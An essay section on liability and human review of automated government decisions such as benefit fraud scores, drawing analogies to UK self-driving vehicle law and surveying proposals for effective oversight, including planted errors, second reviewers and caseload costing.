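Approval before use would fill a gap in the law. According to SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform*, no specific legal framework governs automated decisions by the British state, and it remains unclear whether a public body may lawfully use such a system for a particular statutory duty. Judges developed public law to hold human officials to account, and their usual procedure for reviewing official decisions does not suit automated ones well. The subject is now one of ten projects in the Law Commission's *Fourteenth programme of law reform* (2025). New Zealand has no overarching law on it either, and its Law Commission announced a similar review in *Law Commission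 to review automated decision-making by government* (2026).

Vehicle law also usefully limits approvals to particular conditions. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, whether a vehicle counts as able to drive itself depends on where and in what circumstances it will travel, so a car may pass on motorways and fail in towns. A regulator could likewise approve a fraud score only for claimants with one employer and a stable address, and require officials to decide other claims without it. Suppose the score is wrong for 2% of 900 simple claims and 32% of 100 complicated ones. Officials should not use it for the complicated claims, even if its overall error rate of 5% seems acceptable.

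Naming one responsible company in advance would spare victims from having to work out who is responsible. In a discussion paper on AI, the Law Commission (2025) describes a healthcare provider that orders a diagnostic system from a contractor. The contractor adapts another developer's model, a specialist firm helps to prepare the data, and a further company writes the surrounding software. An injured patient may struggle to establish which of them owed her a duty of care. A public register will show which company is responsible for each self-driving vehicle. The Department for Transport expects that company to have enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life and to pay any penalties and redress.

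The agency is the best party to hold responsible for a benefit decision, because it sets the cut-off score and the officials' workload. It can recover its costs from the software company if their contract allows. A car's owner makes no comparable choices about how the car drives, so it makes sense for the law to hold the manufacturer or software producer responsible instead.

Licences would transfer less well. A licence to run a decision system could cap the number of cases per reviewer, much as the government is considering limits for people who assist driverless vehicles remotely. But withdrawing a taxi operator's licence only takes some taxis off the road, whereas a regulator cannot close a benefits office. It could order the office to process claims by hand, if the office still employs enough people who know how.

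### Is a reviewer like the driver of an assisted car?

The driver of an assisted car has to notice its errors without prompting and can be blamed if she misses one. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, comes close to saying that reviewers of decisions are in the same position. He compares drivers of partly self-driving cars with border police and social media moderators. In all three cases he sees "quasi-automation", his term for an essentially automated process in which a human rubber-stamps the result.

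The police in Wagner's example use software that estimates from booking records and social media which airline passengers may be criminals. They choose the probability above which they will search someone. An officer can in theory ignore a particular lead, but Wagner thinks this is highly unlikely, partly because each search also tests whether the software works. The officer is personally liable for mistakes, while Wagner found no framework for holding the developers liable. His evidence on officers' behaviour is thin, since it rests partly on conversations with people who know the field. He also cites an estimate by the EU's border agency that a guard has an average of 12 seconds to judge a traveller.

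Wagner does not discuss benefits officials, so applying his comparison to them is an inference, though it fits their task well. Elish's Slate article *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016) describes a Tesla on Autopilot that was following another car. When that car swerved to avoid a stopped van, the Tesla sped up and hit the van. The driver did nothing, and explained afterwards that the Tesla "did not brake as it normally does". Tesla responded to such crashes by saying it had told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Similarly, an official who has confirmed 2,000 correct refusals and then confirms a wrong one could explain that the system is normally right, and her manager could point to the training manual.

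A driver can look through the windscreen and see a van that the car has misjudged, but an official reviewing an automated decision may see only the data that misled the system. The driver also has a strong reason to look, because she may be hurt. However, the official doesn't have to react within seconds, and if she has doubts she can telephone the claimant, provided her employer gives her time.

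The comparison is weaker for legal risk. A driver who misses an error can be prosecuted and sued for damages. An English benefits official probably owes the claimant no duty of care, and has more to fear from her employer and the press than from a court. Doctors' legal position is closer to the driver's, so Lawton and colleagues' account of clinicians as "liability sinks" supports the comparison better for medicine than for public benefits.

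### How decisions differ from driving

When a car hits a cyclist, people notice at once and call the police, so investigators know where to start. A claimant whose application fails may assume that the agency was right, and a job applicant rarely learns who got the job or why. By 2025 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had recorded 55 algorithmic tools in British administrative decision-making. The Nuffield Foundation's *Public law litigation in the automated state* warns that a lack of judicial scrutiny may let such decision-making develop unlawfully. Inspectors of automated decisions would have to re-examine random samples, including cases nobody had complained about, rather than wait for reports of incidents as crash investigators can.

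Decisions about people can usually wait, whereas a car on a motorway has to respond within seconds, and this weakens the case for excusing the reviewer. A user-in-charge may have only ten seconds partly because of the traffic, but an official who has 90 seconds has that limit because somebody set her workload. Giving the official more time may be better than excusing her, and would make it fairer to hold her responsible. Some decisions are urgent, though. A child protection worker may have to act the same evening, and a claimant's rent may fall due before anyone has read her file.

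It is also harder to agree on what makes a good decision about a person than on what makes good driving. The road standard of a careful and competent driver leaves room for argument, but almost everyone agrees that such a driver does not hit a pedestrian she could have avoided. There is no similar agreement about how much risk of reoffending a parole board should accept, or whether an employer should prefer experience to potential. Benefit claims lie in between, because the law usually defines who is entitled and payroll records can show whether two employers are really one. A regulator could therefore test a system for checking employment records much as it tests a car, but it would struggle to certify that a hiring system makes the right choices.

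The British Act, as quoted by Milligan, also requires the safety principles to aim for safer roads overall. A similar aim for decisions about people would raise a further difficulty, because a new fraud score might halve wrong refusals but concentrate the remaining ones on people who move often. A minister could call that an improvement, and for most claimants it would be. A road regulator would face a similar choice if self-driving cars saved many drivers and endangered more cyclists. But equality law applies more directly to an agency that sorts people by their characteristics.

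Finally, a car should avoid a pedestrian whatever her reasons for crossing, but a claimant who has moved three times needs somebody to hear that a flood was the cause. Many people would think she deserved a hearing even if the automated score were always right, and compensation cannot replace one. An agency that adopted all the vehicle rules, including approval, insurance and inspectors, would still need a person to hear claimants.

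### A false fraud flag under both regimes

Suppose a caseworker spends 90 seconds on the claimant who scored 87 and approves the refusal. The claimant falls behind with her rent and loses her flat before anyone discovers that her two employers are the same firm.

At present in Britain, the claimant can appeal and recover her benefit with arrears, but probably nobody will pay for the loss of her home. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports the view of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, that there is generally no liability without fault, with an exception for defective products that would probably not cover a fraud score. The agency's liability for its staff does not help the claimant if the caseworker owed her no duty of care. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults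 on draft legal statement on liability* notes that the taskforce also distinguishes physical harm, such as an autonomous vehicle might cause, from purely economic harm, for which English courts are generally slower to award damages in negligence. The caseworker could still face a disciplinary hearing. The software company probably answers only to the agency, under their contract.

Under rules modelled on those for vehicles, the agency would be the named entity. The false flag would count against it whether or not the caseworker had approved the refusal, just as running a red light counts against the company behind a self-driving car. A regulator could order the agency to correct how the system matches employers' names, and could suspend use of the score until it did. An insurer or public fund would compensate the claimant, and could then seek to recover the money from the software company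 if the matching was defective. The caseworker would be immune unless she had tampered with the system or ignored a proper warning.

That warning would be equivalent to a transition demand. If the system found that the two employers had the same address, it would hold back the refusal and send the case to the caseworker with a request to compare the firms' registration numbers. It might give her two working days for a check that takes 15 minutes, and alert her again when the time ran out. If she confirmed the refusal without making the comparison, she would be responsible for that.

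A deadline in days does not ensure that a caseworker has time to check every warning. In a working day of seven and a half hours she can make 30 checks of 15 minutes each, so if the agency sends her 300 warnings a day she will have to ignore most of them. An agency could attach a warning to every case and so return all the responsibility to its caseworkers. Carmakers have less opportunity to do this, because few people would buy a car that issued a warning every minute, whereas a caseworker cannot choose her employer's software. A warning should therefore transfer responsibility to the caseworker only if it identifies what needs checking and she has enough working time to check it.

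The system would not warn the caseworker about the flood, because the claim form has no place to record it. She would keep her immunity, and the agency would be responsible for the form. This division of responsibility is fair, but a timed warning cannot prevent errors that the system cannot detect.

If the caseworker does not respond in time, the system needs a safe fallback, which for a car usually means stopping. For a claimant without savings, a fortnight without money may be the most dangerous outcome, so holding the claim may not be a safe equivalent, even though no money leaves the agency's account. Suppose 100 flagged claims each concern a payment of £400, and 40 of the claimants are honest. If the agency pays them all, £24,000 goes to the 60 dishonest claimants, and if it later recovers a third of that, it loses £16,000. If it holds the payments, the 40 honest claimants have to wait.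 Paying is then the better fallback if the delay does more than £400 of harm to each honest claimant on average, not counting the payment itself, which they eventually receive. The harm easily reaches that level if a claimant is evicted, but not if the delay is short and the claimant has savings.

The sensible default would therefore be to pay regular benefits provisionally, for a limited period, and to hold large one-off payments that the agency could not easily recover. But an agency may later demand repayment from people who were entitled to the money, as Australia's did under Robodebt, so a caseworker should have to examine the claim before the agency recovers anything. In some other fields, such as parole, neither default is safe, because a board that fails to decide could keep a harmless prisoner locked up or release a dangerous one.

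### Should reviewers have immunity?

If Parliament copied the wording of section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, reviewers would gain little, because approving a wrong refusal is hardly ever an offence. A useful immunity would have to protect officials from discipline and clinicians from negligence claims.

The main argument for keeping the organisation liable is that liability should match control. Wagner argues that people's liability should increase with their agency, so those with little agency should not bear much. He also treats heavy liability as a sign that an organisation may have put someone into the process merely to take the blame. If the organisation remained liable regardless of who clicked "confirm", it would have less reason to employ such a person and more reason to pay for reviewers who catch errors.

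Immunity could also help organisations learn about their mistakes. An EU regulation on reporting incidents in aviation, which Wagner quotes, calls for a "just culture" in which pilots and other front-line staff are not punished for conduct in keeping with their training and experience, but can be punished for gross negligence or wilful violations. A caseworker who has not opened a file for weeks will probably keep quiet if she could lose her job for admitting it. If she can admit it safely, the agency has a chance to reduce her workload.

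Critics can reply that immunity weakens care, and the vehicle rules support their argument. When the Law Commission proposed the legislation, it wanted a "bright line" between self-driving and driver support. The user-in-charge gets immunity because the government has found that the car can drive safely without anyone watching. A reviewer's job is to watch, so giving her immunity would be like giving it to the driver of an assisted car, who must still watch the road.

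Suryana (2026) gives this worry some indirect support. One proposition accompanying the dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, is that operators keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. A caseworker who knows that the agency answers for everything may stop seeing any hazard in a refusal. But the proposition also suggests that awareness of the hazard matters more than the threat of punishment. A caseworker who regularly hears what happened to the people she refused might stay more alert than one who is vaguely afraid of a disciplinary hearing.

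A limited immunity addresses much of the objection. It would protect a reviewer from blame for errors she had no fair chance to detect, but she would lose it if she ignored a valid warning or never opened files she had time to read. This rule is less clear-cut than full immunity, since somebody has to judge in each case whether she had a fair chance. It is still better, because it gives her a reason to look at the evidence.

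The other serious objection is that victims may lose redress. If the law declared that a doctor who followed faulty software had done nothing wrong, her patient might also lose the claim against the hospital for her negligence. APIL, an association of lawyers who represent injured people, already fears a "justice gap" if courts find that developers did not legally cause harm resulting from what an AI system learned for itself. The gap would widen if victims could not sue the human overseer either.

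Legislators can avoid this by keeping the employer liable and arranging compensation before they grant the immunity, as Britain did when it made insurers pay for crashes by self-driving cars. The usual reasons for no-fault compensation also apply to large organisations that make automated decisions. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) quotes two of these reasons, that manufacturers can spread losses more easily than individuals and that injured people have trouble proving fault. A benefits agency, for example, can spread the cost of one eviction over millions of claims, and it holds nearly all the evidence.

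Current reform plans would help patients more than benefit claimants. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission proposed extending Britain's no-fault product liability to software and AI systems, however the customer receives them. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026) lists psychiatric illness, damaged property and corrupted data among the harms the proposals cover, but not a refused benefit or a lost job. Where a defect is exceptionally hard to prove, the defendant would have to either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or try to disprove it. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, according to the Law Commission's *Product liability*. Lewis Silkin's *Law Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Product Liability Law* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for a final report.

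No-fault compensation also suits some decisions better than others. A claimant wrongly refused a benefit has lost something she was legally entitled to, and the loss is easy to calculate. A job applicant whom software wrongly ranked 150th has lost only a chance, perhaps a small one, since the employer did not owe her the job and might have rejected her anyway. The Law Commission points out that the law has never imposed liability for every harm, so a gap in liability needs filling only if it defeats the purposes of liability. For hiring, penalties on the employer and a new review of the application may be more practical than compensating every disappointed candidate.

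Compensation would not satisfy someone who wants to know why her claim failed. But a caseworker who is immune from punishment could still be required to explain what she saw and did, to the claimant or to an inspector, and she may explain more honestly if she is not defending herself.

A user-in-charge must prove that they qualify for immunity. A caseworker would find this even harder, because her employer controls the records and may want to blame her. The agency should therefore have to show from its logs that it gave her a clear warning, the relevant documents and enough time. If it cannot, she should keep her immunity and the agency should pay.

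## What would make human review work, and what could replace it?

Human review works best when reviewers can get information the system lacks, have time to do so, and work for an organisation that measures how many errors they catch. If an agency cannot arrange this, it may do better to automate fully and run a good appeals service, or not to use the system at all.

### Green's critique

Green surveyed 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including 23 passed or proposed laws. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress the human decision-maker's discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word precisely. He argues that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies require, and that requiring it makes flawed systems look safe. In London, for example, police officers who checked matches from live facial recognition judged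 them correct three times as often as they were.

Green's best example of false reassurance is a 2016 case, *State v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them, so courts have no reason to use one that isn't allowed to change any.

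Human oversight also moves responsibility away from the people who chose the system. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the chief of police blamed the officers who used it, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they put a tool with that record into use.

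The argument about responsibility holds even if some reviewers are good at their job. The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is less well supported, because much of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks, and a study of child protection staff in Allegheny County found that they resisted wrong scores. Green mentions that study but gives more weight to the many unfavourable ones.

### Evidence and public approval before use

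Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm for important decisions before it does so. It would first have to show that the use does not cross a "red line". He thinks police facial recognition crosses that line because it would be unjust even if it were accurate. The agency would then consider how much discretion the decision needs, and whether tests show that the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection. The table gives his recommendations.

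| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides alone or nearly alone | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would have to test them together, because an accurate algorithm does not guarantee good joint decisions. Researchers would first test laypeople in a laboratory, because they are quick to recruit, and then the officials who would use the system. The agency would publish the results and could not start using the system until the public or an elected body approved it. Green models this approval requirement on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council must hold a public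 meeting and give its approval before city departments use surveillance technology.

Such a test might have stopped Robodebt. If the Australian government had compared averaged incomes with the payslips in 100 old cases, it would have found false debts before it sent any letters.

Approval takes time, however, and delay does harm if the new system is better than the old procedure. Suppose officials decide 520,000 claims a year and get 8% wrong, while a new system would get 5% wrong. A year of tests and hearings would then result in 15,600 additional wrong decisions. Green's rule also requires evidence for the algorithm but lets officials keep using methods that may never have been tested. And a council could approve a harsh system because benefit claimants are unpopular.

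The proposal also does little for someone whom an approved system wrongly refuses. The claimant with the fraud score of 87 still needs somebody to look at her payroll records, even if the council approved the system last year. Green rightly says that review on complaint is slow and that many people lack the means to ask for it, but public approval doesn't give her another way to have her case checked. His proposal is therefore better as an addition to appeals than as a replacement for them.

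### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sarah Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions an overseer must meet to reduce risk effectively. The overseer must have the power to change the outcome, know enough to recognise the risk and respond to it, be in control of their own actions, and have intentions that suit the role.

Overseers need real power to change decisions. In 2020 the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not alter how it applied the algorithm, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). Overseers also need self-control, which can fail without any fault in their character if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Their intentions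 can go wrong if they have two roles. For instance, a recruiter whose employer wants only the best candidates may not want to correct an automated ranking in favour of people who look weaker on paper.

The conditions are hard to use as a test because each is a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much is enough. American bail judges have legal authority and access to the case file, and most presumably mean well, yet most of those Angelova and colleagues studied made poor decisions when they overrode the algorithm. These judges may not have known enough, but nobody could have told that from their working conditions, so an agency still has to measure how well its reviewers decide.

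Overseers may also become careless or start to share their employer's interests. The researcher Johann Laux therefore proposes "institutionalised distrust", an idea from democratic theory. Democracies limit terms of office and let courts review official decisions because those in power may fail. As EDPS summarises the proposal, organisations would have to justify their systems in detailed reports, rotate the people who supervise them, involve several people in decisions, and give each supervisory body a narrow mandate. People could challenge the results in court. Organisations would also publish how well their oversight performs in tests and whether it is genuine or symbolic.

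The drawback of rotation is that an auditor who leaves after two years takes her knowledge of the system with her. Publishing test results seems the most useful of these ideas, because an agency would struggle to present its reviewers as a safeguard if the results showed that they catch 4% of errors.

### Deciding before seeing the system's answer

An official who sees a high fraud score first is more likely to notice facts that fit it. If she has to record her own decision before the software shows the score, the score cannot influence that decision. Green cites experiments in which deciding first improved the results of people working with algorithms. But people tend to be less accepting of a system when they have to think about the case first, which could lead them to reject good advice.

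The method is most useful if disagreement prompts a closer look. Suppose a system gets 5% of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, an official working alone gets 10% wrong, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 1,400 cases, which include 450 of the system's 500 errors. A colleague who examined those 1,400 files would have a good chance of finding most of the mistakes. In practice the errors will overlap more than this, because the official and the system may lack the same facts.

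The method saves little work, so an agency might use it only for a sample of cases. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, suggests regularly testing how staff decide without the system. Such tests would also show whether staff are losing their skills.

### Planting known errors

Airport security staff may search thousands of bags without seeing a weapon, and people who rarely find anything become less watchful. Threat Image Projection software addresses this by inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately telling screeners whether they caught or missed them. The EDPS recommends similar checks for automated decisions, but cites no figures for how much the technique improves detection.

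A benefits agency could plant false refusals among real ones, as the Dutch regulator has also suggested, and remove them before any letter goes out. It should plant correct refusals of the same kinds too, because officials rewarded only for finding errors could score well by overriding everything.

Planted errors measure a team's catch rate more precisely than one person's. An official who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. If 30 officials each see 20 planted errors, the estimate for the whole team is accurate to within about four percentage points. An agency should therefore not discipline an official for one bad month.

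The agency also has to vary the errors it plants. If they all involve misspelled employers, officials will become good at noticing misspelled employers.

### Sending only uncertain cases to people

If a system can identify which of its answers are doubtful, officials can concentrate on those. One method, conformal prediction, makes the system produce a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The system's designers choose how often the set must contain the right answer, say 95% of the time. If the set contains only "pay", the system pays, but if it also contains "ask for documents", an official chooses between the two. Sterz and colleagues report that for certain tasks, decisions were more accurate when people could choose only from the proposed set.

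The 95% is an average over many cases, so it does not protect any particular claimant. The method also cannot catch errors the system is confident about. Suppose a system makes 500 errors in 10,000 decisions and refers 1,500 cases, which contain 300 of the errors. Officials who catch 60% of the errors they see will correct 180, but no one will review the 200 errors that were not referred. The claimant with the score of 87 could easily be among those 200. The EDPS warns that systems often cannot detect the limits of their own abilities.

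Under the ICO's draft guidance, the unreferred cases would count as solely automated, so the agency would have to give those claimants the legal safeguards. The agency should also check a random sample of high-confidence decisions. The EDPS gives 10% as an example rate and wants the sample to include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. Sampling usually comes too late to help the person whose case is sampled, but it can reveal a fault before the system repeats it in later cases.

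### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can make decisions worse if either reviewer can override the system alone. In the table, the system gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong. Each reviewer has a catch rate of 40% and a false override rate of 3%, and their mistakes are independent.

| Who can override | System errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 200 | 285 | 585 |
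| Either of two reviewers | 320 | 561 | 741 |
| Two reviewers, only if they agree | 80 | 9 | 429 |

Requiring agreement gives the fewest errors in total but corrects only 80 of the system's mistakes. If the system's mistakes are all wrongly refused benefits, an agency might reasonably prefer to let either reviewer override. It could also send disagreements to a third, more experienced person. In this example she would receive about 790 files, and if she decided 80% of them correctly, about 350 errors would remain.

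These results depend on the reviewers judging separately. EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which the second person sees the first one's decision, from parallel review, in which neither knows the other's decision. Parallel review is better for finding errors, since a junior official who sees her manager's decision may not want to contradict it. EDPS recommends independent review by more than one person for decisions with legal effects, and a documented way to break ties.

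### Protecting staff who override

Reviewers need to be able to disagree with the system without harming their careers. Clerks in Polish job centres had the legal power to change a profile assigned by the profiling system, but EDPS reports that managers in some centres discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above.

The EDPS suggests writing the power to override into the job description and letting staff halt the whole system, without fear of reprisal, if they suspect a general fault. After a failure, the organisation should look for the underlying cause rather than someone to blame. Limited immunity for reviewers would support this.

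Sterz and colleagues warn that an overseer who must file a report after each override may leave an output unchanged if she doubts she can justify the change well. An agency could ask for equally detailed reasons for a random selection of confirmations, so that agreeing with the system is not always easier.

### Caseloads and cost

These measures help little if officials have no time to read the files. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during review, and breaks for people who make distressing or high-stakes decisions. It does not set a maximum number of cases, which would have to depend on the decision. The AI Act leaves workloads largely to the deployer, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address context as a cause of automation bias.

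Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims a week, and each official can spend 30 hours a week on files after leave, training and meetings. An official costs £40,000 a year, including overheads.

| | 2 minutes per case | 20 minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of review per week | 333 | 3,333 |
| Officials needed | 12 | 112 |
| Cost per year | £480,000 | £4,480,000 |
| Cost per case | £0.92 | £8.62 |

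The longer review costs £4 million more a year. If the system gets 5% of cases wrong, it makes 26,000 errors a year. Suppose officials catch 10% of them in two minutes and 60% in twenty. The longer review then corrects 13,000 more errors, at about £308 each, which is good value if a wrong refusal costs a claimant her rent. If the system gets only 0.5% of cases wrong, each additional correction costs about £3,080. These figures ignore false overrides, in which officials overturn correct decisions. Including them would make review look worse, especially for the more accurate system.

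An agency can reduce the cost by reviewing only refusals. If it refuses 2,000 of the 10,000 claims, 23 officials could review them all at 20 minutes each. Wrong payments would go unchecked, but they do not usually leave anyone without money for food.

Even with more time, reviewers may find the work dull. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), based on workshops where participants helped design the overseer's job, recommends stimulating tasks, autonomy and a chance to master the work. It suggests that people who find the job satisfying may be more inclined to do it well. An official who also hears appeals would have more variety than one who only confirms refusals, and would learn what the system gets wrong.

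### When no one should review each case

If a system is measurably more accurate than its reviewers, checking every case may cost millions and, as Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest, add errors. Green criticizes government algorithms, but he would let a trustworthy one decide alone or nearly alone when the decision needs little discretion. He adds that in such cases too much human involvement could lower the quality of decisions. Calculating a benefit from verified payroll records might be one such case.

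An agency could stop reviewing every decision and still have people check some of them. With the same 10,000 claims a week, six officials could spend 20 minutes on each of 500 randomly chosen decisions. If 300 people complained, another 20 officials could spend two hours on each complaint and telephone the claimant. The agency would need 26 officials instead of the 112 required to review every claim, and people who complained would get a much more careful hearing than a 20-minute review allows.

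However, the system's accuracy has to be measured against correct decisions, and past decisions may have been wrong. A system that copies officials who wrongly refused people with unstable addresses will look very accurate if the agency tests it against those officials' decisions. High average accuracy can also hide poor accuracy for a particular group. Full automation relies on wronged people to complain, which many never do. The random sample helps with this only if the agency then looks for everyone affected by the faults it finds. In the EU, the agency would also need a law that authorises fully automated decisions, or another exception under Article 22 of the GDPR.

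An appeal will not satisfy people who want a human to hear them before the decision, whatever the error rate. Their objection is weakest for decisions that are only arithmetic and strongest for decisions such as parole, where the person's own account may change the right answer.

### When not to automate

The EDPS advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. Green similarly argues that if an agency trusts an algorithm only with many overrides, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. This leaves less room for individual review than many laws assume, because very inaccurate systems should not be in use and reviewers have little to correct in very accurate ones.

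Proper review can also remove most of the savings from automation. If an official needs 25 minutes to decide a claim from scratch and 20 to review the system's answer properly, the agency needs 139 officials without the system and 112 with it. The 27 salaries saved, about £1.1 million a year, must outweigh the cost of the software and its maintenance, as well as the harm done when officials defer to wrong scores. An agency that expects much larger savings is probably planning for officials to spend less than 20 minutes on each case.

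Decisions that people make without automation have faults too. Officials can be biased, two of them may treat the same claim differently, and a backlog can leave claimants without money for months. Refusing to automate is therefore hard to defend if a tested system would make fewer and less harmful mistakes. It is easier to defend for decisions that require weighing conflicting values. Green argues that a system's accuracy, however high, cannot settle how a judge should weigh a defendant's liberty against the risk of another crime.

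An agency that rejects a scoring system can still use software. Green sees promise in research on tools that support a decision without recommending one. For the claimant with two employers, such a tool could find the payroll records without producing a score of 87 to sway the official. The official could use the time saved to ask the claimant why she had moved.
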